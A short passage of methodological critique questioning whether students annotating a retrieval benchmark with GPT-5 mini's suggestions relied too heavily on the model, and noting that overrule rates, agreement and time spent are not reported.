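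The main risk is that the students relied on the model's suggestions, as the TREC assessors may have done when they could see GPT-4o's grades. Li and colleagues don't report how often the students overruled GPT-5 mini, how often they agreed with each other or how long the work took. At the BrowseComp-Plus rate of 24 minutes per question, the 3,588 kept questions alone would have taken about 1,400 hours, or roughly 360 hours for each student. Having the model propose passages should make the work faster, but without those figures readers can't tell how much of any time saved came from less careful checking.
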